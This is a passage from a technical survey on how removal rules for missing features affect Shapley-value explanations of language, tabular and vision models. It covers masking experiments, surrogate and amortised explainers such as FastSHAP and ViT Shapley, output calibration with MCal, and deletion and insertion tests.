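Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested five removal rules on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa:

- Attention mask: the token stays in place, but the network can't use it when processing the other tokens.
- Mask token: the mask token replaces the removed token.
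- Zero vector: zeros replace the token's embedding.
- Slice out: the token is deleted and the gap closed.
- Marginalise: the prediction is an average over substitutes from a language model.

They trained each model ten times on film reviews (SST-2) and ten times on sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other (SNLI). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the drop in accuracy. They applied every removal rule to the same tokens, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting inputs were.

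The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the next rule by a maximum that ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. For BERT on film reviews, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. For RoBERTa, slicing out was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask. Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

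This last result is surprising, because marginalising is meant to keep the text natural. With perfect substitutes and a perfect classifier, it would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words, so the low accuracy must come from flaws in the substitutes or the classifier. Those flaws needn't involve unnatural text. When 80% of a review is missing, the language model generates most of it and can easily produce a fluent review with the wrong opinion. Accuracy is therefore a better guide to unfamiliarity for the other four rules, though still not an exact one, because slicing out also hides where the gaps were. The mask token may have done well because both BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on masked text.

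Hase and colleagues also argue that off-distribution inputs let irrelevant factors influence explanations. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always gives the same input, which never occurred in the training data. The output for that input depends largely on the random starting weights and on the designer's choices, such as the strength of regularisation.

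For example, suppose two training runs produce models that both give the one-word text "fine" a 60% probability of being positive. If the mask token alone gets 20% from the first model and 80% from the second, the attribution of "fine" is 0.4 in the first and −0.2 in the second, even though both models make the same prediction for the word.

A more common objection is that, with off-distribution inputs, it is impossible to tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak, because for a given trained model the replacement clearly caused the change. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and explanations affected by the random seed don't meet this expectation. They acknowledge that the seed can also affect predictions on ordinary text,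 but there the training data limit its influence.

The accuracy figures support this argument only indirectly, since they don't measure how much explanations vary between training runs. However, training the models on texts with missing tokens almost eliminated the differences between the removal rules tested, which suggests that these differences arose mainly because the models were unfamiliar with such texts.

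### When a natural substitute pushes the prediction

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, shows how a plausible substitute can distort a Shapley value. A BERT classifier labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. For one marginal contribution of "plot", the words "is", "fun" and "but" are kept, and a language model replaces "confusing" with "brief". The classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a probability of 0.0347 for the negative label. When "plot" is also removed, the language model replaces it with "practice", and the probability for "practice is fun but brief" is 0.5147. The marginal contribution of "plot" is $0.0347 - 0.5147 = -0.48$, so "plot" seems to be strong evidence against the negative label.

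Marginal removal, which replaces the absent words with words from a random training text, can have similar problems. If "a bright sheen" is removed from "most new movies have a bright sheen", words from another review can turn the sentence into "most new movies have an extraordinary bore".

Lu considers the contribution of "plot" wrong because a reference ranking places the word second, after "confusing", among those that support the negative label. NLP researchers proposed candidate rankings, and the reference is the one that did best on a set of quantitative tests. It may differ from the model's true ranking, which might not have been among the candidates. Under conditional removal, the contribution isn't an error if "practice" is a likely substitute, because the review is less negative with "plot" than with "practice". But when only a few substitutes are sampled, an unusual one can have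 too much influence.

The proposed remedy is to prefer a replacement $x_i'$ that is uninformative about the label, meaning that $p(y \mid x_i') = p(y)$. Lu notes that this isn't sufficient, because a word can be uninformative alone but informative in combination with others.

To avoid estimating $p(y)$, Lu prefers replacements that leave the model as uncertain as possible and multiplies the output by a measure of that uncertainty. With $L$ labels, the value without feature $i$ becomes

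$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat H(x_i')\, f_y(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad \hat H(x_i') = -\frac{1}{\log_2 L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid x_i')\log_2 p(y_j \mid x_i').$$

With two labels, a replacement gets a weight of 1 if it makes both equally likely and 0.47 if it gives one of them a 90% probability.

Maximum uncertainty matches the original criterion only if the labels are equally common. If 90% of emails are legitimate, an uninformative word should leave the probability that an email is legitimate at 90%. The method would instead select a word that lowers it to 50%, even though such a word is strong evidence of spam.

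Because the method doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, it can also credit a word that doesn't affect the output. Suppose the model's output is 0.9 with either the original word or its replacement, and the replacement has a weight of 0.47. The word's contribution is then $0.9 - 0.47 \cdot 0.9 \approx 0.48$ instead of 0. Such attributions can violate the null-player condition, so they are no longer Shapley values of the model's output.

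In tests with BERT on five datasets, the reweighted attributions were better than the unweighted ones at identifying words that changed the prediction when replaced by padding. They still agreed only weakly with a human ranking of the words, with a rank correlation of at most 0.23. A low correlation isn't necessarily a failure, because the model may use different words than a person would.

### Features and values for generated text

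For large language models, treating every token as a feature gives too many coalitions when the prompt is long, and tokens are often too small to mean anything alone. Features can instead be sentences, list items, fields of a record or whole documents. A coalition is then a prompt that contains only some of these parts.

The Shapley formula also needs a number for each coalition. If the answer is known in advance, $v(S)$ can be its probability. Naudot and colleagues use a different measure for free text in llmSHAP. Their prompts list a patient's symptoms, each treated as a feature, and ask for the most likely disease. GPT-4.1-mini answers the full prompt and every partial one, and a second model converts the answers into vectors. The value $v(S)$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for coalition $S$ and the full prompt.

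This value function measures how similar the model's answer from a coalition is to its original answer. Different wording can lower the similarity even if the diagnosis is the same. The measure also does not capture changes in confidence. If a rash makes flu less likely but the model answers "flu" with or without it, the rash gets an attribution near zero. Using the probability of "flu" as the value would give the rash a negative attribution.

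An empty string is a valid prompt, so Naudot and colleagues use the model's answer to it for $v(\emptyset)$. The attributions then explain the difference between the model's answer to the full prompt and its answer when given no information.

### Random answers and efficiency

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same coalition can have a different value each time. This can break efficiency. With two features, the attributions add up to

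$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr].$$

Normally $v(\{1\})$ cancels out, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. But if two runs of the model on the prompt for $v(\{1\})$ give 0.8 and 0.6, an error of $\tfrac12(0.8 - 0.6) = 0.1$ remains.

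Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by running the model once on each coalition and caching the output. This also reduces the number of runs from about $d \cdot 2^d$ to $2^d$ for $d$ features. However, caching makes the explanation look more certain than the model's behaviour is, because another set of outputs could give different attributions that also satisfy efficiency.

They also prove that uncached attributions satisfy the symmetry and null-player conditions, but the proof assumes that the observed values are exactly equal. When the model's answers are random, a symptom that has no effect on their distribution can still change the observed value and get a non-zero attribution.

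Averaging several answers per coalition reduces this noise. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging alone doesn't restore efficiency if the analyst draws new answers each time a coalition appears. Caching the averages would solve both problems but require more runs.

### Omitting whole fields of a record

Some language models classify table rows that have been converted to text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Removing single tokens can create false data. If the tokeniser splits "50" into "5" and "0", deleting the "5" changes the person's age to 0. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) therefore treats each field as one feature and removes its name and value together, leaving the instructions around the row unchanged.

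Their value function compares the class probabilities for the full record, $P$, with those for a coalition, $P_S$. If $M$ is the average of the two distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, P_S) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S\,\|\,M),$$

and $v(S) = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P, P_S)/\ln 2$. The class probabilities come directly from the model's next-token probabilities, so no random answers are involved. Different spellings of the same label, such as "Yes" and "yes", count together.

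This measure doesn't indicate the direction of a change. Suppose the model gives a person a 70% probability of a high income. If omitting a field raises this to 90%, $v$ falls from 1 to 0.95, and if omitting it lowers the probability to 50%, $v$ falls to 0.97, so the field gets positive credit in both cases.

TabSHAP's scores aren't exact Shapley values, as Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge. A field's score is the average $v$ of the sampled coalitions that contain it minus the average $v$ of those that don't. The method always includes the leave-one-out coalitions and draws the others with equal probability, so its scores are closer to Banzhaf values than to Shapley values.

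The method then subtracts the lowest score from all scores and rescales them to add up to 1. Raw scores of 0.3, 0 and −0.1 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so a field with no effect gets a fifth of the credit.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested TabSHAP on an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on income and heart-disease records. Removing fields in the order TabSHAP ranked them lowered the probability of the predicted class faster than removing them in a random order or in the order given by a separate tree model. The test omitted fields by the same rule TabSHAP uses to compute its explanations, so it couldn't show whether omission itself misleads the model. A record with half its fields missing is still easy to read, but it differs from the complete records used for fine-tuning.

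### Neutral phrases and last year's report

An analyst can replace a phrase with a neutral one instead of omitting it. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) uses this form of baseline removal for financial text. In one example, FinBERT, a model that scores the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1, gives 0.94 to text saying that a company reported "strong earnings for this quarter" and −0.04 to the neutral version, "financial statement for this year". The attributions are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". When "stable" replaces "strong", it gets 0.57 and "earnings" gets 0.34, because "stable" means little without the noun.

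In another example, a language model estimates the probability that a text describes a technology company. Chen and Guo remove the words "AI" and "lending" by deleting them, which works well here because every coalition leaves a complete sentence.

| The company is a leading … | Probability of "technology" |
|---|---|
| marketplace | 0.24 |
| AI marketplace | 0.82 |
| lending marketplace | 0.05 |
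| AI lending marketplace | 0.56 |

"AI" raises the probability by 0.58 when added first and by 0.51 when added second, so its attribution, the average of the two, is about 0.55. "Lending" lowers the probability by 0.19 when added first and by 0.26 when added second, so its attribution is about −0.22.

Chen and Guo prove that attributions based on replacing phrases with neutral ones follow common-sense rules. For example, if replacing a phrase with its neutral counterpart doesn't raise the model's score in any context, the phrase's attribution can't be negative. The analyst still has to choose the neutral phrase.

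They also applied the method to the risk section of Silicon Valley Bank's annual report for 2022, the year before the bank collapsed. The section has six headings, and the text under each was one feature. GPT-5.2 rated the risk described in each of the 64 coalitions from 0 to 10. Over 30 runs, the full text averaged 10.0. The attributions were 4.04 for credit risks, 2.75 for market and liquidity risks, about 1 for each of three other headings, and 0.22 for general risks.

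The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, from 3.92 to 4.15 for credit risks, but they only measure variation between runs. Chen and Guo consider the result reasonable given the collapse, but they also describe rising interest rates and a lack of liquidity as central causes, and these risks got less credit than loan losses. GPT-5.2 is also newer than the collapse, so it may have identified the bank and drawn on training data about what happened. The score is also at the top of the scale, so several headings might each be enough to bring it close to 10, in which case the Shapley value would divide the credit among them.

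For these reports, Chen and Guo use two baselines. Comparing a report with an empty text shows how much each heading contributes to the risk score. Comparing it with the previous year's text shows how much each heading contributes to the change in the score, so a heading with the same text in both years gets zero even if it describes a serious risk.

### Models that accept any string

Large language models can process any string, and their training data include lists, fragments and misspelled sentences, so they don't need a stand-in for missing words. However, they may not handle every partial prompt as they would ordinary text. If a prompt asks for a diagnosis but contains no symptoms, the model may ask for more information, and a similarity score would then compare the original diagnosis with a question. A mask token can also carry meaning for a model that hasn't learned to ignore it. For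 example, the model may treat "[mask]" as a redaction or a gap to fill in.

Even a perfectly familiar sentence, such as "The film is good", can be a poor stand-in for absence.

The evidence on large language models is mostly indirect. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that deleting tokens can shift inputs away from the training distribution and that scores are comparable only under the same removal rule. It also describes ReAgent, a method for generative models that replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) studies models that predict each token from the ones before it. One of its tests removes or restores 5% of the tokens at a time and measures how often the predicted class changes. The class could change because evidence was lost or because the altered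 text is unfamiliar to the model. To separate these causes, researchers could remove the same tokens from a generative model's prompts under several removal rules and compare its accuracy, as Hase and colleagues did with BERT and RoBERTa.

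## Training or adjusting a model to accept missing inputs

The choice between removal rules hardly mattered once Hase and colleagues had trained their text classifiers on inputs with missing tokens. An analyst can also define a feature's absence this way, by training a model to make sensible predictions from partial inputs instead of looking for a harmless replacement value. Some methods train a second model, and others retrain the original. The method that needs the least computation leaves the original unchanged and corrects its outputs.

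### The surrogate and its optimum

A surrogate model $g$ learns to predict the output of the original model $f$ from partial inputs. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a complete input $x$ from the data and compute $f(x)$.
2. Draw a random coalition $S$.
3. Replace the features outside $S$ with a mask value that never occurs in the data.
4. Adjust $g$ so that its output for the partial input, $g(x_S)$, moves closer to $f(x)$.

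The original model runs only on complete, real inputs, so its behaviour on artificial ones can't affect the result.

Frye and colleagues measure closeness by squared error, which leads to the conditional expectation. For a fixed coalition, let $m(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - m(X_S))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(m(X_S) - g(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

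When the square is expanded, the cross term $2\,\mathbb{E}[(f - m)(m - g)]$ is zero because, among inputs with the same present features, $m - g$ is constant and $f - m$ averages to zero. The surrogate affects only the second term on the right, which is zero when $g = m$. The best surrogate therefore returns exactly the value function of conditional removal, and training it doesn't require modeling the distribution of the absent features. A single network can do this for all coalitions if it is flexible enough and every coalition can occur in training.

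The error can't reach zero because of the first term, which measures how much the output of $f$ varies among inputs that share the same present features. No surrogate can predict that variation. In the earlier example, $f = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. When both features are absent, the training target is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so the best prediction is 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. When only $x_2$ is present, the target always equals $x_2$, so the surrogate can predict it perfectly. The unused $x_2$ therefore gets the same attribution of 1/4 as under conditional removal.

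Frye and colleagues compared the squared errors of three methods on test data. The autoencoder is the generative model that fills in absent features. Exact matching was possible only for the drug survey.

| Dataset | Marginal removal | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
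| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

By the equation above, a method's error exceeds the minimum by its average squared distance from the true conditional expectation. If exact matching gives the minimum for the drug data, this distance is 0.0005 for the surrogate, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0198 for marginal removal. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.14 in a predicted probability. For the other three datasets the minimum is unknown, so the table ranks the methods but doesn't show how far the surrogate is from the true conditional expectation.

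The surrogate has an advantage here because it is trained to minimise exactly this error. The autoencoder has to learn the whole distribution of the data, including patterns that don't affect $f$. The surrogate's error also varied less over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 to 0.0009 for the autoencoder. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many model runs for the same precision, because it returns an average directly instead of drawing samples. But each new model needs its own surrogate, whereas one autoencoder can serve every model trained on the same data.

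### FastSHAP and attributions in one pass

With a surrogate, each value $v(S)$ takes a single model run, but a Shapley value still requires many coalitions. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this computation by training another network, the explainer, which takes a complete input and returns all its attributions at once.

The explainer can learn without any precomputed Shapley values, because Shapley values are also the solution of the regression behind Kernel SHAP. They minimise

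$$\mathbb{E}_{p(S)}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \textstyle\sum_{i \in D}\phi_i = v(D) - v(\emptyset),$$

where $p(S)$ is proportional to the Kernel SHAP weights. Kernel SHAP solves this problem separately for every input. FastSHAP replaces each $\phi_i$ with an output $\phi_i(x)$ of the explainer and minimises the average error over the training data. If the explainer is flexible enough, has enough data and satisfies the constraint, its optimum is the exact Shapley value for every input.

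The constraint is efficiency, which a network's outputs don't satisfy automatically. FastSHAP can enforce it by spreading the missing amount equally over the features:

$$\phi_i(x) + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(D) - v(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{j}\phi_j(x)\Bigr).$$

If the explainer returns 0.3, 0.2 and 0 and the total should be 0.8, the missing 0.3 is split equally and each feature gets another 0.1. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step brings the attributions as a whole closer to the true Shapley values. It can still make an individual attribution worse, as it does here if the third feature should get zero. Another option is to add a term to the training loss that penalizes the missing amount. Jethani and colleagues used equal splitting for tabular data but neither method for images, so their image attributions need not add up to the change in the output.

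The reference values for three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features came from running Kernel SHAP until it converged. Ordinary Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per explanation to come as close to these values as FastSHAP did in one pass, and the most efficient sampler needed 200 to 500. On a fourth dataset, FastSHAP had a similar advantage whether $v$ came from a surrogate, marginal removal or baseline removal. FastSHAP therefore speeds up attribution under any removal rule, but it also reproduces that rule's faults.

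For the image tests, Jethani and colleagues used ResNet-50 classifiers and divided each picture into 196 regions. On 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they measured how often the classification stayed the same as they removed the most important regions or kept only those. The figures are areas under the resulting curves. A good explanation has a low area for removal and a high one for keeping.

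| Method | Removing | Keeping | Minutes for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, baseline of zeros | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,090 |
| Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| FastSHAP, surrogate | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

Replacing the zeros with a surrogate improved both scores of Kernel SHAP. This is evidence for the surrogate, although the model that scored the partial images was trained in much the same way. The last two rows use the same value function, so exact calculations would give identical attributions, and the difference between them is estimation error. The scores don't show which method is closer to the exact Shapley values, which could not feasibly be computed for these images.

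The times in the table exclude training, which took 73 minutes for the surrogate alone and 146 minutes for FastSHAP. On these figures, the explainer saves time when there are more than about 125 images to explain. For CIFAR-10, a larger dataset of small images, the break-even point is about 720 images.

An explainer can also learn from precomputed attributions. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) does this and reports explanations up to 60 times faster than with traditional methods. It also notes that the explainer, unlike a sampler, always gives the same answer for the same text. This removes random variation, but any systematic error in the explainer recurs every time. The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the training examples. Covert, Kim and colleagues note in *Stochastic Amortization* that exact attributions are often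 infeasible to compute.

### ViT Shapley

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) combines a surrogate and an explainer in a method called ViT Shapley. The surrogate is a copy of the classifier, fine-tuned on images with missing patches. Attention masking hides the patches and has much the same effect as dropping their tokens.

Like FastSHAP, ViT Shapley trains the surrogate with the KL divergence between $f(x)$ and $g(x_S)$ instead of the squared error. The optimum is the same. For given present features, the part of the expected loss that depends on $g$ is $-\sum_c m_c \log g_c$, where $c$ runs over the classes, and this is smallest when $g = m$. Training draws the number of visible patches uniformly, which matches the equal weight the Shapley formula gives each coalition size.

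Covert and colleagues first tested how well different removal rules work with and without this fine-tuning. They removed random patches and measured the KL divergence from the predictions for the complete images. Most rules did well with less than a quarter of the patches missing, but with more missing, all the rules without fine-tuning became much worse, including attention masking. After fine-tuning, attention masking and black patches did about equally well, and better than everything else. Training with absent patches therefore seems to matter much more than how the network represents them. The fine-tuned networks had been trained to minimise this same divergence, but their advantage also appeared in accuracy.

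The explainer is another vision transformer, trained like FastSHAP's and with the missing amount spread equally over the patches. Covert and colleagues prove a bound on its average error, measured as the Euclidean distance between the estimated and the exact attributions:

$$\text{average error} \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(L - L^*)}, \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}.$$

Here $L$ is the explainer's loss and $L^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values. For 196 patches, the error is at most about 3.4 times the square root of $L - L^*$, so training that reduces $L$ to $L^*$ also reduces the error to zero. This justifies the training method, but an analyst generally can't use the bound to calculate how accurate a finished explainer is, because $L^*$ is generally unknown. It isn't zero, since no sum of separate attributions can reproduce a game with interactions. In a direct comparison,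 ViT Shapley was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 120,000 model runs per image.

Covert and colleagues also removed patches from most to least important and averaged the probability of the correct class across all the removal steps. A lower average means the explanation ranked the important patches higher. MURA is a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

| Ranking of patches | ImageNette | MURA, abnormal X-rays |
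|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 |
| Best other method | 0.779 | 0.537 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.694 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 |

Leave-one-out was hardly better than a random order on ImageNette, as expected when neighbouring patches carry similar information. The evaluation used the same fine-tuned classifier that defines $v(S)$ to make predictions with patches removed, so it measures how well the attributions describe that surrogate. ViT Shapley also performed best when a separately trained model made the predictions from partial images.

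### Salvage and guided masks

Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *Salvage*, change both the loss of the explainer and the coalitions it trains on. Their explainer gives every patch two scores per class: $\phi_i^+$ for when the patch is visible and $\phi_i^-$ for when it is hidden. The scores predict the classifier's probabilities for a masked image,

$$u(S) = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i^+ + \sum_{i \notin S}\phi_i^-\Bigr),$$

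where the softmax turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. (With two classes, a sigmoid does the same job.) Training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $u(S)$ and $v(S)$, and the attribution of a patch is $\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-$.

The second change is in how masks are sampled. Naouar and colleagues found that random masks often produce an unbalanced training set, in which the predicted class has a high probability for nearly all masked images or a low one for nearly all of them. They therefore draw the number of patches uniformly but choose the patches according to the current attributions. For example, if three patches have attributions of 0, 1 and 3, their probabilities of being chosen first are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Half of the masks favour the important patches and the other half hide them.

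Naouar and colleagues call the results estimated Shapley values, but this is doubtful. The sum inside the softmax equals $\sum_i \phi_i^- + \sum_{i \in S}(\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-)$, so the explainer fits an additive model, as Kernel SHAP does. But it fits the scores before the softmax, has no efficiency constraint, and uses the guided masks in place of the Shapley weights. If the scores were exactly additive, the choice of masks would affect only the speed of learning. When patches interact, the choice also changes the optimum, because the explainer fits the more frequent coalitions more closely.

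Naouar and colleagues tested the attributions by removing patches once in increasing and once in decreasing order of importance, then taking the difference between the two average probabilities. Salvage scored higher than ViT Shapley on all four datasets, with 51.3 against 40.3 percentage points on ImageNette and 68.6 against 65.3 on MURA. The new loss without guided masks scored higher than ViT Shapley on three datasets and slightly lower on MURA. Adding guided masks clearly improved the scores on ImageNette and MURA but added less than one point on photographs of pets and of white blood cells. The second comparison used a measure that draws patches with their attributions as weights, much as the guided sampler does, so it may overstate the benefit. None of these scores measures how close the attributions are to exact Shapley values.

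Salvage's explainer can also replace the classifier, since adding up the $\phi_i^+$ of all patches gives a prediction for the complete image. This prediction was correct for 98.9% of the images on ImageNette, compared with 99.7% for the original classifier, and for 93.3% on pets, compared with 95.9%. The explanation and the prediction then come from the same network. The final sum is easy to read, but the network computes each patch's score from the whole image, and that computation is as opaque as before, so Naouar and colleagues go too far in calling the classifier fully transparent.

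### Training the original model with random masks

A developer can train the original model with random masks from the start. The model then learns to estimate $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of each label given the present features, so $v(S)$ is its own output for the partial input and no surrogate is needed. Covert and colleagues repeated their image tests with such a classifier and got similar results.

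Training with masks works for a model that nobody has deployed yet. If a hospital already uses a model trained without masks, retraining it produces a different model, and the attributions describe the new one. In the example with two identical columns, ordinary training can produce $f = x_1$. Masked training has to produce a model that returns $x_1$ when $x_1$ is present, $x_2$ when only $x_2$ is present, and 1/2 when both are absent. The masked model uses $x_2$, so an attribution of 1/4 to $x_2$ is correct for it, but the deployed model never uses $x_2$.

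The training target also affects whether attributions can explain the deployed model's mistakes. If a deployed classifier labels every seal as a sea lion, a surrogate trained on the classifier's outputs learns to predict "sea lion" for partly hidden seals, and its attributions show which parts of the picture lead to the mistake. A network retrained with masks on the correct labels may not make this mistake, in which case its attributions can't explain it. A surrogate is also a separate network, but its errors shrink as its outputs approach the deployed model's average output given the visible inputs.

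### MCal: correcting the outputs

Retraining takes access to the model's weights and considerable computation. MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose for missingness bias, changes only the logits, which are the scores that a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Run the frozen classifier $f$ on complete inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
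2. Choose a masking rate, hide that fraction of the features at random, and record the logits $z$ for the masked inputs.
3. Fit an affine map, $R(z) = Wz + b$, so that the corrected logits predict the class recorded in the first step. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for other masking rates, with a separate map for each.
5. To explain a prediction, correct the logits of every coalition with the map for the nearest masking rate, and pass the results to SHAP or LIME.

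For $K$ classes, $W$ has $K^2$ entries and $b$ has $K$, so a brain-scan classifier with four classes needs only 20 numbers per map. In one set of tests, every fit took at most five seconds. The loss is convex, so training is guaranteed to find the best affine map for the training data, though even the best map may be a poor correction.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. They blacked out image patches for a vision transformer, replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS" for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and filled in column averages for XGBoost, a tree-based model. They measured the bias by the KL divergence of the predicted classes. On one of the three image datasets, the divergence was 0.170 for the unmodified model, 0.150 with attention masking and 0.0088 with MCal. On one of the three tabular datasets, MCal lowered it from 0.102 to 0.00002, while XGBoost's built-in treatment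 of missing values raised it to 0.213.

Retraining on masked inputs left a divergence of about 0.006 on each tabular dataset, 0.0007 on brain scans, 0.027 on chest X-rays and 0.022 on breast tissue images. It worked less well for Llama, leaving 0.170 and 0.152 on two sets of medical exam questions. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often did better than retraining, but the comparison was uneven. MCal had a separate map for each masking rate, while one retrained model had to handle them all. With only one map for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Retraining also hid each feature with probability 1/2. With 196 patches, about 95% of the training images would have between 84 and 112 patches hidden, so almost none would be lightly or heavily masked.

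### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude from these results that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs, not a flaw in what the model has learned. This is right when masking shifts the logits by the same amount for every input. Suppose a classifier's tumour logit minus its healthy logit is 2 for a scan with a tumour and −2 for a healthy one. If masking half the patches lowers both differences by 3, to −1 and −5, the classifier labels both scans healthy. Adding 3 to each difference restores the original predictions.

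If masking instead changes both differences to −4, no function of the logits can distinguish the two scans, even if the tumour is still visible. A surrogate could distinguish them because it receives the remaining patches.

The two methods have similar targets, and the relation between them can be made exact. Let $\hat c(X)$ be the class predicted for the complete input and $Z$ the logits for the masked one. At a given masking rate, the best possible correction that uses only the logits is

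$$P(\hat c(X) = c \mid Z = z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(\hat c(X) = c \mid X_S) \,\big|\, Z = z\bigr].$$

The probability inside the brackets is the output of an ideal surrogate trained on predicted classes. The outer average runs over all partial inputs that produce the same logits. MCal therefore can't distinguish between partial inputs to which the frozen model gives the same logits, and its restriction to affine maps can lose further differences. Although MCal can correct a general bias towards "healthy", it can't recover a tumour that black patches have made undetectable in the logits.

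The KL divergence can't distinguish these cases because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so accuracy is a better test. Sridhar and colleagues write in one place that MCal improves accuracy at every masking rate and in another that accuracy is comparable with and without it, which suggests a modest gain. If the divergence fell a lot but accuracy changed little, many individual predictions would still be wrong.

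MCal also trains on the predicted class rather than its probability. If the classifier gives a scan a 60% probability of a tumour, a surrogate's target is 0.6 and MCal's is 1. This distorts predictions even for complete inputs, because Sridhar and colleagues also fit a map for a masking rate of zero. The target there is always the class with the highest logit, so scaling up all the logits keeps reducing the loss, and training pushes the predictions towards certainty. The value $v(D)$ then differs from $f(x)$, and the attributions add up to the wrong total. An analyst can avoid this by leaving the logits of complete inputs uncorrected.

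The separate maps have a side effect on Shapley values, because adding a patch sometimes moves the coalition into the range of another map. The corrected output can then change even if the model's logits don't, and that change is attributed to the patch.

The tests of the explanations are hard to interpret for a related reason. On brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and found that the predicted class's probability fell less with MCal. They took this as a sign of better rankings. But MCal trains the corrected model to keep its original prediction when patches are missing, so the probability could fall less even with a random ranking. It also fell less when they removed the highest-ranked patches, which is consistent with this effect. Scoring random rankings with and without MCal would show how much of the improvement comes from the rankings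 themselves.

The evidence for the claim also comes mostly from tasks with few classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each map would have 1,001,000 parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that MCal can overfit when there are many classes. They suggest a diagonal $W$, which reduces the count to 2,000 but can only rescale and shift each logit separately. Such a map could make "maze" less likely for every masked photograph, but it could restore "flatworm" only if the flatworm logit still stood out.

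## Testing attributions when the test itself removes features

The tests of MCal, TabSHAP and ViT Shapley all removed features in the order given by an explanation and recorded how the prediction changed. Researchers rely on such tests because nobody knows the true importance of every pixel to a large network. But these tests need their own rule for removing features, and the choice of rule can determine which attribution method scores best.

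### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes an input's features one after another, starting with those an attribution method ranks as most important. It runs the model after each removal and adds up the outputs. A low total is good, because the output should fall quickly when important features are removed first. The insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores the original values, most important first, so a high total is good.

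Both totals come from the same value function $v$ as the Shapley value. If the ranking is $u_1, \ldots, u_d$, then

$$\text{deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} v\bigl(D \setminus \{u_1, \ldots, u_k\}\bigr), \qquad \text{insertion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} v\bigl(\{u_1, \ldots, u_k\}\bigr).$$

In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$, filling feature $i$ with the value $b_i$ always lowers the output by $a_i = \beta_i(x_i - b_i)$. This is also the feature's Shapley value under baseline removal with the same fill. The deletion total is

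$$d\,f(x) - \bigl(d\,a_{u_1} + (d-1)\,a_{u_2} + \cdots + a_{u_d}\bigr),$$

which is lowest when the features with the largest $a_i$ go first. A deletion test that fills with grey therefore gives the best possible score to Shapley values computed with grey, and the same holds for any other fill.

For example, let $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(0.4, 1)$, where the output is 2.2. One test replaces removed features with zero, and another replaces them with random noise between 0 and 1. The noise averages 0.5, so in a linear model it has the same expected effect as a mid-grey fill.

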